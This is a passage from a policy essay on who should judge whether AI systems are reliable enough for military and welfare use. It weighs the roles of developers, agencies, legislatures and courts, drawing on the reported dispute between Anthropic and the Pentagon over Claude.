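Developers, agencies, legislatures and courts all have some claim to decide whether a system is reliable enough:

| | Knows most about | Stands to gain | Answers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | How it trained the model and where the model fails in tests | Sales and reputation | Shareholders, customers and regulators |
| Agency | The task, the working conditions and the cost of a mistake | Speed, savings or military strength | Elected leaders, legislators and courts |
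| Legislature | Which risks the public will accept | Votes | Voters |
| Court | The evidence that the parties bring to one case | Little directly | Higher courts and the law |

Neither the developer nor the agency can apply the decision rule alone. Anthropic may know how often Claude misidentifies objects in its own tests, but it doesn't know under what conditions the military would use the model or how many people a missed attack would kill. The Pentagon knows more about both but can't inspect how Anthropic trained Claude. A benefits office and its software supplier are in the same position because the supplier knows how often the software misreads a payslip, while the office knows how soon a wrongly refused claimant would lose her flat.

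It therefore makes sense to let either of them prevent a use on grounds of reliability, the developer by not supplying the system for it and the agency by not buying. One objection is that two vetoes will block some good uses. This is a serious problem if only one company makes an adequate product, because its refusal then amounts to public policy. In February 2026, however, the Pentagon also had contracts with Google, OpenAI and xAI. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking a veto over military operations, but Anthropic could withhold only its own product, and Hegseth had told the company that he had many other suppliers to choose from.

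A developer that wants the sale and an agency that wants the savings may both overlook the same weakness, so their agreement isn't enough to show that a use is safe. The agency should at least test the system under its own conditions, as the Pentagon does with Claude, and someone who gains from neither the sale nor the savings should see the results.

Legislatures are badly placed to judge a particular model. The two statutes that Hegseth used date from 2010 and 2018, before Claude existed. The courts disagreed about his designations partly because one statute requires a bad motive and the other, on the majority's reading, does not. But a legislature can require agencies to publish test results and can decide who has to prove that a system is ready. It also has the best claim to settle the surveillance dispute, which is about what the government may do to citizens rather than how often Claude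 makes mistakes. After Hegseth's ultimatum, Senator Mark Warner called on Congress to pass binding rules for AI in national security. Until it does, a company's contract may impose a limit that the law does not, and the company can drop that limit at any time.

Courts usually get involved late and defer to the government on military matters. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation while it heard the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court compared the financial harm to one company with the danger of "judicial management" of how the military obtains AI during a war. Judges are also in no position to choose an acceptable error rate for a weapon, but they can check whether an official's stated reasons match the evidence, as Lin did by comparing Michael's memorandum with his emails.

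The people who would suffer most from a system's errors have little say in whether it is reliable enough to use. A claimant can at least vote, complain to her representative and appeal against a refusal, but a civilian abroad whom an autonomous weapon mistakes for a soldier has no vote in the country that fired it, and an appeal after the attack would come too late to protect him.
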